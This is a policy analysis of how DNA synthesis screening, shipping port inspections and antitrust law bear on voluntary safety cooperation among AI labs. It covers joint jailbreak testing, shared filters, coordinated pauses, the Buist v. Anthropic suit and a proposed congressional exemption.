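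The consortium's members did hardly better than non-members. According to *Spanish Flu Killed 50 Million* (Miller, 2025), 12 of the 13 members in the test shipped the orders, which means 24 of the 25 non-members did too. The difference between 92% and 96% is not significant in a group this small. The researchers had lightly disguised the orders, so members might still stop an undisguised one more often than non-members would, but anyone planning an attack would presumably try a disguise too.

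The companies broke no law. Esvelt pointed out that the consortium had asked Congress for regulation because its members didn't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorized customers but had nobody to tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of a foundation that funds work in this field, reports that others hotly debated the test's methods. It adds that several unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, also found the industry's screening inadequate.

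### What screening costs and why some companies skip it

Software that compares a DNA sequence with a list of known dangers is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and a reviewer assisted by AI cost $1.18. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so the human check costs 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check costs less than 2%.

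A fixed cost like screening matters more as DNA gets cheaper. According to Epstein and colleagues, companies told the US government in 2020 that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while the cost of expert staff did not fall.

A company that skips screening saves money and probably loses nothing. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might never trace the DNA to the company that made it. IFP concludes that companies won't screen unless they have to, because screening costs them money and brings them almost no private benefit. Such a company is Varian's low-benefit participant, who sets the level of protection in a weakest-link case.

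IFP nevertheless rejects the idea that one company without screening undoes the work of all the others. Its counterexample is LoJack, a radio transmitter that American car owners began installing in the 1980s to help police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't see which cars carried it, and thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one.

A simple calculation shows when the same could be true of DNA. Suppose that companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, that the authorities permanently stop half of the buyers who are caught, and that the rest try again. If a share q of companies screen, an order placed at random is caught with probability c = 0.9q. The buyer's eventual chance of success is then

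(1 − c) / (1 − 0.5c).

| Companies that screen | Success if the buyer chooses at random | Success if the buyer knows a company that doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | No such company |

The weakest-link claim holds completely in the last column and not at all in the middle one. Similarly, in IFP's more detailed model, screening achieves almost nothing when few companies do it, but the benefit grows quickly once more than half take part, provided that buyers can't tell which companies screen. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, even though such lists would bring those companies business.

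The calculation also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the authorities never stopped anyone, a buyer who kept trying would succeed in every row.

### American rules for DNA in 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced a framework that had let synthetic DNA companies vouch for their own screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which includes verification and penalties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also place test orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can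 lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only those customers can carry on without screening. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

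Two bills would close the gap. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The other, a House bill, has been in committee since August 31 (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

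The industry mostly wants such a law, since companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with companies that don't. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter supporting one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Other countries are at different stages of regulation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists a proposed EU law with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, voluntary guidance in Britain and a stalled bill in New Zealand. China has no national policy, although large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI belong to the consortium. American rules can still influence foreign sellers, because American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA.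 IFP spoke to a company in Germany that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### Ships that choose their own regulator

Shipping has relied on this kind of pressure from the customer's side since 1982. International law makes the country where a ship is registered, its flag state, responsible for the ship's safety. An owner can register a ship almost anywhere, even in a country where neither the owner nor the crew has ever lived. Seafarers' unions call such a registration a flag of convenience. Registries earn fees from each ship, which gives countries a reason to attract owners with low taxes and lenient inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together now register more than 40% of the world's shipping by carrying capacity.

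In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France bore the damage but had no say over how Liberia supervised its ships. France and its neighbors did control their own ports, and in 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities began to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding.

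An inspector who finds serious defects can detain a ship, which then earns nothing until the owner repairs it, and the ports can ban a ship after repeated detentions. The authorities also sort flags into white, grey and black lists according to how often they have detained each flag's ships, and they inspect ships under badly rated flags more often. An owner who chooses a lax flag pays lower fees but risks more delays, so a registry that wants good customers has a reason to turn bad ships away. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both flags of convenience by the unions' definition, have long been on the white list.

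Inspectors detained more than 9% of the ships they examined in 2000 and about 4% in recent years. The figures aren't fully comparable, because in 2011 the authorities changed how they select ships. Inspectors also miss some defects. A few hours on board may not reveal corrosion deep inside a tank. The *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, after port inspectors had examined it several times.

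The larger weakness is that inspectors can check only the ships that enter their ports. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Many avoid strict ports, and change flags often or fly the flag of a country that never registered them. They still pass close to European coasts.

### Five conditions compared

| Industry | Number of firms | Visibility of lapses | Penalty for a lapse | Shared reputation | State backing |
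|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A few dozen utilities, all in INPO | High to peers and federal inspectors | Embarrassment, higher premiums, shutdown | Very strong | A regulator with inspectors at the plants |
| Chemicals, before outside certification | Well over 1,000, of which a minority took part | High for accidents, low for daily practice | Almost none | Strong | None for the program itself |
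| DNA synthesis, before November 2026 | About 200, of which some two dozen took part | Low, unless someone places test orders | Almost none | Moderate | Mostly voluntary guidance |
| Shipping, since 1982 | Thousands of owners, a few large registries | Partial, when an inspector boards | Delay, detention, a ban | Weak | Strong in port |

Having a small number of firms helps but isn't essential, since port inspection has had some success with thousands of shipowners. A shared reputation isn't enough. After Bhopal, it gave chemical companies a reason to join Responsible Care but little reason to comply, because a member that did nothing had the same good reputation as the rest. The two more successful cases differ most clearly from the other two in having penalties and state backing.

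Four cases can't prove a general rule, and because penalties and state backing occur together in these cases, we can't tell which matters more. The 2009 dispute over DNA screening is an exception, because criticism alone defeated the lower standard, perhaps because the industry was small and outsiders could compare the two proposals before any company had adopted the cheaper one. Cooperation without oversight can also slow safety improvements, as it did when American carmakers agreed to delay smog-control devices.

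### How AI labs measure up

There are fewer leading American labs than there were nuclear utilities. But INPO included every nuclear operator, whereas the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In this respect, the forum and the accord are more like the DNA consortium, which covers most of the market but leaves out many of the sellers a determined buyer would try.

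Some lapses by AI labs are easier to detect than lapses in any of the other industries. SecureBio can test a public model's refusals from an ordinary account, while Esvelt's team got the FBI's approval before it ran a comparable test of DNA makers. But outsiders can't check a lab's vetting or the security of its weights. By IFP's reasoning, publishing test results also carries a risk, because a ranking of safeguards shows malicious users which models have the weakest ones. The risk is probably small for open-weight models, since their weak safeguards are already known. For hosted models, testers can reduce it by giving the lab time to fix a weakness before they publish.

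Penalties are light. The accord has none, and the $1 million California can charge for a violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. The labs also have no shared insurer that charges careless members more. They could set one up, and it might work for frequent, traceable losses such as data theft. It would work less well for an engineered pandemic, because the damage could exceed any fund and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used.

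It is doubtful that the labs are hostages of one another in Rees's sense. The scandal over Grok's images in January 2026 got X into trouble with regulators, but there is little sign that rival labs suffered, and they may even have gained from the contrast. A catastrophe would probably be different, since legislators would be unlikely to restrict only the lab responsible. But the nuclear, chemical and shipping reforms all came after a disaster had shown companies or governments what they stood to lose. DNA makers have had no such disaster, and IFP thinks this is one reason many of them still don't screen.

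The American government can force a lab to withdraw a model, as it did in June 2026 when its export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. That penalty was severe, but it wasn't for breaking a published safety standard, so other labs couldn't learn from it how to avoid the same penalty. Peach Bottom's owner, by contrast, knew which practices it had to correct before the plant could restart.

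### Where the analogy fails

Unlike the utilities of 1979, AI labs compete for the same customers, so a lab that helps a rival improve its safeguards may also help it win a contract. Labs also replace their models every few months, while a reactor can run for decades with much the same design. An inspection every two years makes sense for a power plant, but an AI model audited on that schedule would be long out of date by the next audit.

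An even more important difference is that the other industries all have a physical point of control. A reactor stays where it is, a ship has to unload somewhere, and a DNA maker has to deliver a parcel. Governments can use a lab's need for customers, cloud computing and access to large markets in a similar way, which gives them some control over hosted models from abroad. But a person who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need to pass through any such point again.

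Some kinds of misuse can still be stopped at a later, physical step. Someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen will usually need synthetic DNA to make it, and a DNA company can refuse the order whichever model gave the advice. Screening orders would protect the public from misuse of the least restricted model as well as the strictest, which may be why the heads of four AI companies asked for screening to be mandatory. For now, the American screening policy applies only to buyers who receive federal research money.

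## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

When labs agree on a common minimum safety standard, they are competitors agreeing on what they will sell. American antitrust law limits such agreements, and labs often give it as a reason for not cooperating more. How strict the limits are depends on the agreement. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is probably legal under current law, but a court could treat a joint pause in development much like a price-fixing cartel.

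### How courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must also prove that separate companies agreed on something, so a lab that decides alone to withhold a model doesn't violate Section 1.

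Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. These cases can take years, and defendants win most of them.

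A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, which means the court presumes harm and won't consider any justification. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output by making or selling less. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive.

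A joint pause looks like an output restriction, because the labs agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to output restrictions, if they have little experience with the type of arrangement or if the product couldn't exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court did this for college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams can't play one another without common rules. The labs could argue that courts have never seen a safety pause, but they could hardly argue that AI can't exist without one. They could also lose under the rule of reason, as the NCAA did.

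Antitrust law can be enforced by the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can collect three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year because labs had agreed to improve their models more slowly, the losses would total $240 million and the award would be $720 million. Any one of the labs could have to pay the full award, and federal law would give it no right to make the others contribute.

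### Why safety is a weak defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer first and discuss the fee afterward. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do careless work, and that badly designed structures would endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Any exception for an industry has to come from Congress. The Court did not decide whether low bids led to worse engineering.

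The labs' case for a pause resembles the argument the engineers lost, since the labs too would be saying that competition makes their product unsafe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from a lab. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a test result. But under the rule of reason, courts weigh effects on competition, and saving the lives of people outside the market doesn't obviously count as one.

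Some safety measures can avoid this problem because they help competition. If all labs publish results from the same jailbreak test, a hospital can compare their models and choose the safest, which gives each lab a reason to improve. The labs could defend such a test as a way to compete on safety, a defense that the engineers' case doesn't rule out.

### Two inquiries into carmakers

Courts and regulators also have practical reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce smog. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their research and patents, which could have brought cleaner cars sooner. But the government alleged they had also agreed that none of them would install a device before the others were ready or advertise a lead over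 them.

According to the complaint, the carmakers left a device that captures engine fumes off their 1962 models and didn't fit it nationwide until 1963. They also told California that they couldn't control exhaust before the 1967 models, but did so on their 1966 models after the state approved devices from outside manufacturers. The carmakers settled in the fall of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to restrain one another in this way again.

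Fifty years later, the department investigated carmakers over a plan to reduce pollution. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted a plan with California to cut emissions from new cars faster than the Trump administration wanted. The department asked whether the four had illegally agreed with one another, rather than each dealing separately with the state. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June, John Elias, a lawyer in the department, told Congress that the department's political leadership had ordered the inquiry the day after critical tweets by President Trump.

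The alleged 1960s deal set a ceiling, because no company was supposed to get ahead of the others, while the 2019 plan set a floor that any company could exceed. A common minimum for AI safeguards would also be a floor, as long as the labs didn't promise to wait for one another before introducing something better. But the 2019 inquiry shows that the government may still investigate such an agreement, especially if it dislikes the agreement's purpose. The Justice Department closed that inquiry without a court ruling, so the labs can't cite it as a precedent.

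### Five kinds of cooperation ranked by risk

| What the labs do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share weaknesses and incidents | Low | Each lab still decides for itself how to respond |
| Use common tests | Low | Customers can compare models more easily |
| Use common filters | Low if voluntary, moderate if binding | The labs limit part of what they sell but can still compete on the rest |
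| Agree on who gets access | High | Some customers lose every supplier at once |
| Pause together | Highest | The labs agree to make and sell less |

Felstead expects few serious problems with shared incident reports or with labs that test each other's models. If anyone sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold most such projects. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The Act may cover some weaknesses in AI models, but a jailbreak that produces biological advice does not fit its wording well.

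Labs can also warn one another about dangerous customers, which would help with users who switch labs after a ban. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about buyers who were abusing contracts to get more cement than they were entitled to. Each company remained free to decide whether to sell. Labs that shared evidence about a banned user and also agreed that they would all refuse that user would be closer to an illegal boycott.

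Shared tests carry more antitrust risk when labs use them on unreleased models, because a rival can learn what a model does and when it is due for release. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Using an outside tester that keeps the details confidential avoids most of this problem.

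A lab can publish the design of a filter, and rivals can copy it, with little antitrust risk. The risk grows if labs contract with each other to block the same questions, since customers then can't get those answers from any of them. An agreement covering only the most dangerous topics would be easier to defend than one that also blocked ordinary biology questions. The labs would also have to set their prices independently. Agreeing on a surcharge to pay for their filters would be price fixing, however good the filters were.

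Agreements to limit access are legally riskier because they create plaintiffs with obvious losses. Suppose the leading labs agreed to offer their best hacking models only to 200 vetted companies. A small security firm that they all turned away could show exactly which customers it lost as a result. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that coordinated limits on a release could resemble an output restriction and so be illegal per se. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted access to such models, as far as is known without an agreement between them.

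### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of a pause that begins when a model fails a test, and Felstead assesses them.

| Version | What the labs promise | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little concern |
| Contract among labs | To notify one another and stop work | Considerable risk of per se illegality |
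| Shared auditor | Each promises the auditor to stop, even when a rival's model fails | Easier to defend, but still works like a joint restriction |
| Law | To obey a legal requirement | No violation |

The problem remains even with a shared auditor, because a failure by one lab still stops work at another. Objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would strengthen the labs' argument that their agreement should be judged under the rule of reason.

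A pause is more likely to hold if the labs commit to it, notify one another of failed tests, allow inspections and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. If labs gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty can keep them from breaking the agreement, but it is also among the best evidence a plaintiff could use. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but the labs would have less reason to trust it.

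Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models if its rivals are careful avoids some of this risk because the company set this policy alone. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff can't rely only on competitors' similar behavior, since each may have watched the others and made its own decision. But if rivals made matching promises in response, a court might treat the exchange as an offer and acceptance.

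OpenAI's charter is similarly ambiguous. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it would probably need an agreement to assist the rival, and Felstead thinks that agreement might count as an illegal output restriction.

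### Routes that already exist

Companies that want reassurance before they cooperate can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department reviews their plan and answers that it doesn't intend to sue, that it might, or that it won't say. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that somebody may exploit tomorrow. The agencies can choose to work faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But a letter doesn't bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff.

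The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection to joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, the labs would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. Labs could develop a common jailbreak test under this law, but the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause. It also protects work under a contract, so it does little to help researchers who need to talk right away.

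Standard-setting bodies can write safety rules for a whole industry under the protection of the same research act. To stay within the law, they need open procedures that no group of companies can control. In 1980, steel companies learned that a proposed electrical code would allow plastic pipes for wiring, which competed with their steel pipes. They recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association responsible for the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest of the companies, Allied Tube, could be liable, even though the company had argued that plastic pipes were a fire hazard. A standards body for AI would face the same danger if the big labs wrote tests that only they could afford to pass.

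A government order gives the best protection, since a company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with its competitors. An official's encouragement doesn't give companies immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline, even though some officials had known about the plan and may have approved of it. The White House accord therefore doesn't immunize its signatories.

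The Defense Production Act gives the government an option between ordering companies to cooperate and merely encouraging them. The government can supervise a voluntary agreement for national defense, and companies that follow the agreement have an antitrust defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Labs could rely on this defense only if the administration wanted them to cooperate.

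Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than talk of an antitrust waiver suggests. The argument is convincing for sharing information, testing and voluntary standards. None of these routes reliably protects labs that privately agree to a pause.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they judged cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the law had changed and the document relied on outdated policy. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

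The guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research when at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. A collaboration among the leading labs would probably have qualified for neither, so when the agencies withdrew the guidelines, the labs lost general reassurance more than any firm protection.

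By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to address AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance specific to AI security by August. In mid-November many of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for it.

It is hard to know how much safety work the uncertainty has prevented. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. He said that the members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. These companies have a strong commercial interest in stopping copycats, so their caution suggests that the legal fear is real. On other subjects, a company that doesn't want to help its rivals may use antitrust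 law as an excuse. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation.

### The request for a waiver

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei urged the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but thought the labs could start work without an exemption.

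Three days after the essay, Ferguson responded that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson called this a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. This opinion is compatible with the earlier dissent, because a regulator can want clear guidelines and still oppose an exemption.

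The administration took a similar view. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators. The article describes the exemption they sought as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Yet in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The administration seems to object much less to cooperation against Chinese copying than to an agreed slowdown.

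Some critics of large companies agree with the administration on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has some economic basis. A pause would cost the labs sales, but it could also save them billions of dollars in computing and protect the companies already in front. A company can be sincerely concerned about catastrophe and still notice these benefits, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive was decisive.

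### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that the labs illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order ending the agreement.

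Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

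The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the labs. They argue that if Amodei thought the talks needed one, the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway. A cautious company that asks whether cooperation is legal may therefore find the question used later as evidence that it had doubts.

The plaintiffs object to a private deal between labs in place of public rules. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that any lab may slow down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), and they don't object to labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

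Publicly supporting an idea falls short of committing to carry it out. The plaintiffs will need to show that the labs agreed on a slowdown, and Lehane's several weeks of joint work could have been about tests or information instead. They will also have to show a loss. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November, which makes it harder to argue that slower progress had already harmed subscribers. Internal company evidence of an agreed schedule would make the case look much stronger.

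No ruling had been reported by early December, but the suit may still influence what the labs say. Amodei described Anthropic's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral," wording a lawyer would also recommend.

### The bill in Congress

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would give labs protection that existing routes don't. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two House sponsors. People at the Law Reform Institute wrote Just Security's article about the bill. The institute developed an earlier proposal, advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

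The bill would let companies share information, help one another and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. They could do so only to address certain risks:

- theft or weaponization of AI, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapons
- serious danger to critical infrastructure
- a large loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off
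- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorized access that does so or that one of the four countries directs

A company that relied on the bill would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address one of these risks. It would need internal controls to stop staff from using a rival's information for anything else. Before a coordinated delay, it would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the danger.

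The "exclusively" condition may be the hardest to meet. A lab that is three months behind gains commercially when the leader pauses, and its employees may say so in emails. The condition makes abuse harder, but a cautious legal department might still advise against a pause. The bill also would not force any lab to take part, so the least restrictive lab could ignore a pause and attract the customers the others gave up.

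In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should create any exemption. The Schiff–Banks bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Exemption, guidance or regulation

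Supporters of an exemption cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some uncertainty remained because private plaintiffs could still sue, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. An article in Just Security suggests that this law may hardly have changed what was legal but made companies much more confident. The article warns that another 20 months would be too long for AI.

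Most of the experts the Chamber consulted favor agency guidance rather than a new law. They think courts can already tell useful cooperation from a cartel, and that review letters, if issued promptly, would reassure companies enough. One cites the "long history" of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another points out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Others would leave the law as it is and rely on standard-setting bodies, although one of them concedes that fear of lawsuits may then prevent some useful cooperation.

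Supporters of agency guidance and supporters of an antitrust exemption disagree less than they seem to about everyday safety work. The law is already fairly favorable to labs sharing jailbreaks and using common tests, and guidance could remove much of the remaining fear. Guidance would help much less with an agreement to pause, because there is a serious risk that the agreement would be per se illegal, and no agency can stop subscribers from suing. The value of an exemption therefore depends largely on whether labs should be able to arrange a pause privately at all.

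One of the Chamber's experts would leave antitrust law unchanged and regulate AI before it causes harm, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to control the risks themselves. Felstead also thinks a legal duty to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, though the least likely to come soon. Labs that obeyed such a law wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, but legislators would have to choose the thresholds, and a bad choice would bind every lab.

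### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but even a serious restriction can in principle be exempt. The agreement has to improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in the market. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if it finds an infringement.

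In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which washing machine makers with more than 95% of European sales promised to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines. This reduced choice, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of better machines, and the companies still competed on price and quality. A minimum standard for AI filters would have a similar structure. The labs would have to show that their own customers shared in the benefit, which is plausible if the filters help prevent a pandemic, because customers could catch the disease too.

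The Commission took a different view of an agreement to limit safeguards. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. All three could clean it more thoroughly than the law required, but they had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and avoided competing to do better. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tanks.

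Labs therefore have a clearer argument for a common minimum safety standard under European law than under American law. A pause by every leading lab would be harder to justify, because it could suspend competition on the feature that matters most to many customers. The labs sell in both markets, so an exemption from Congress would not protect them from European law.
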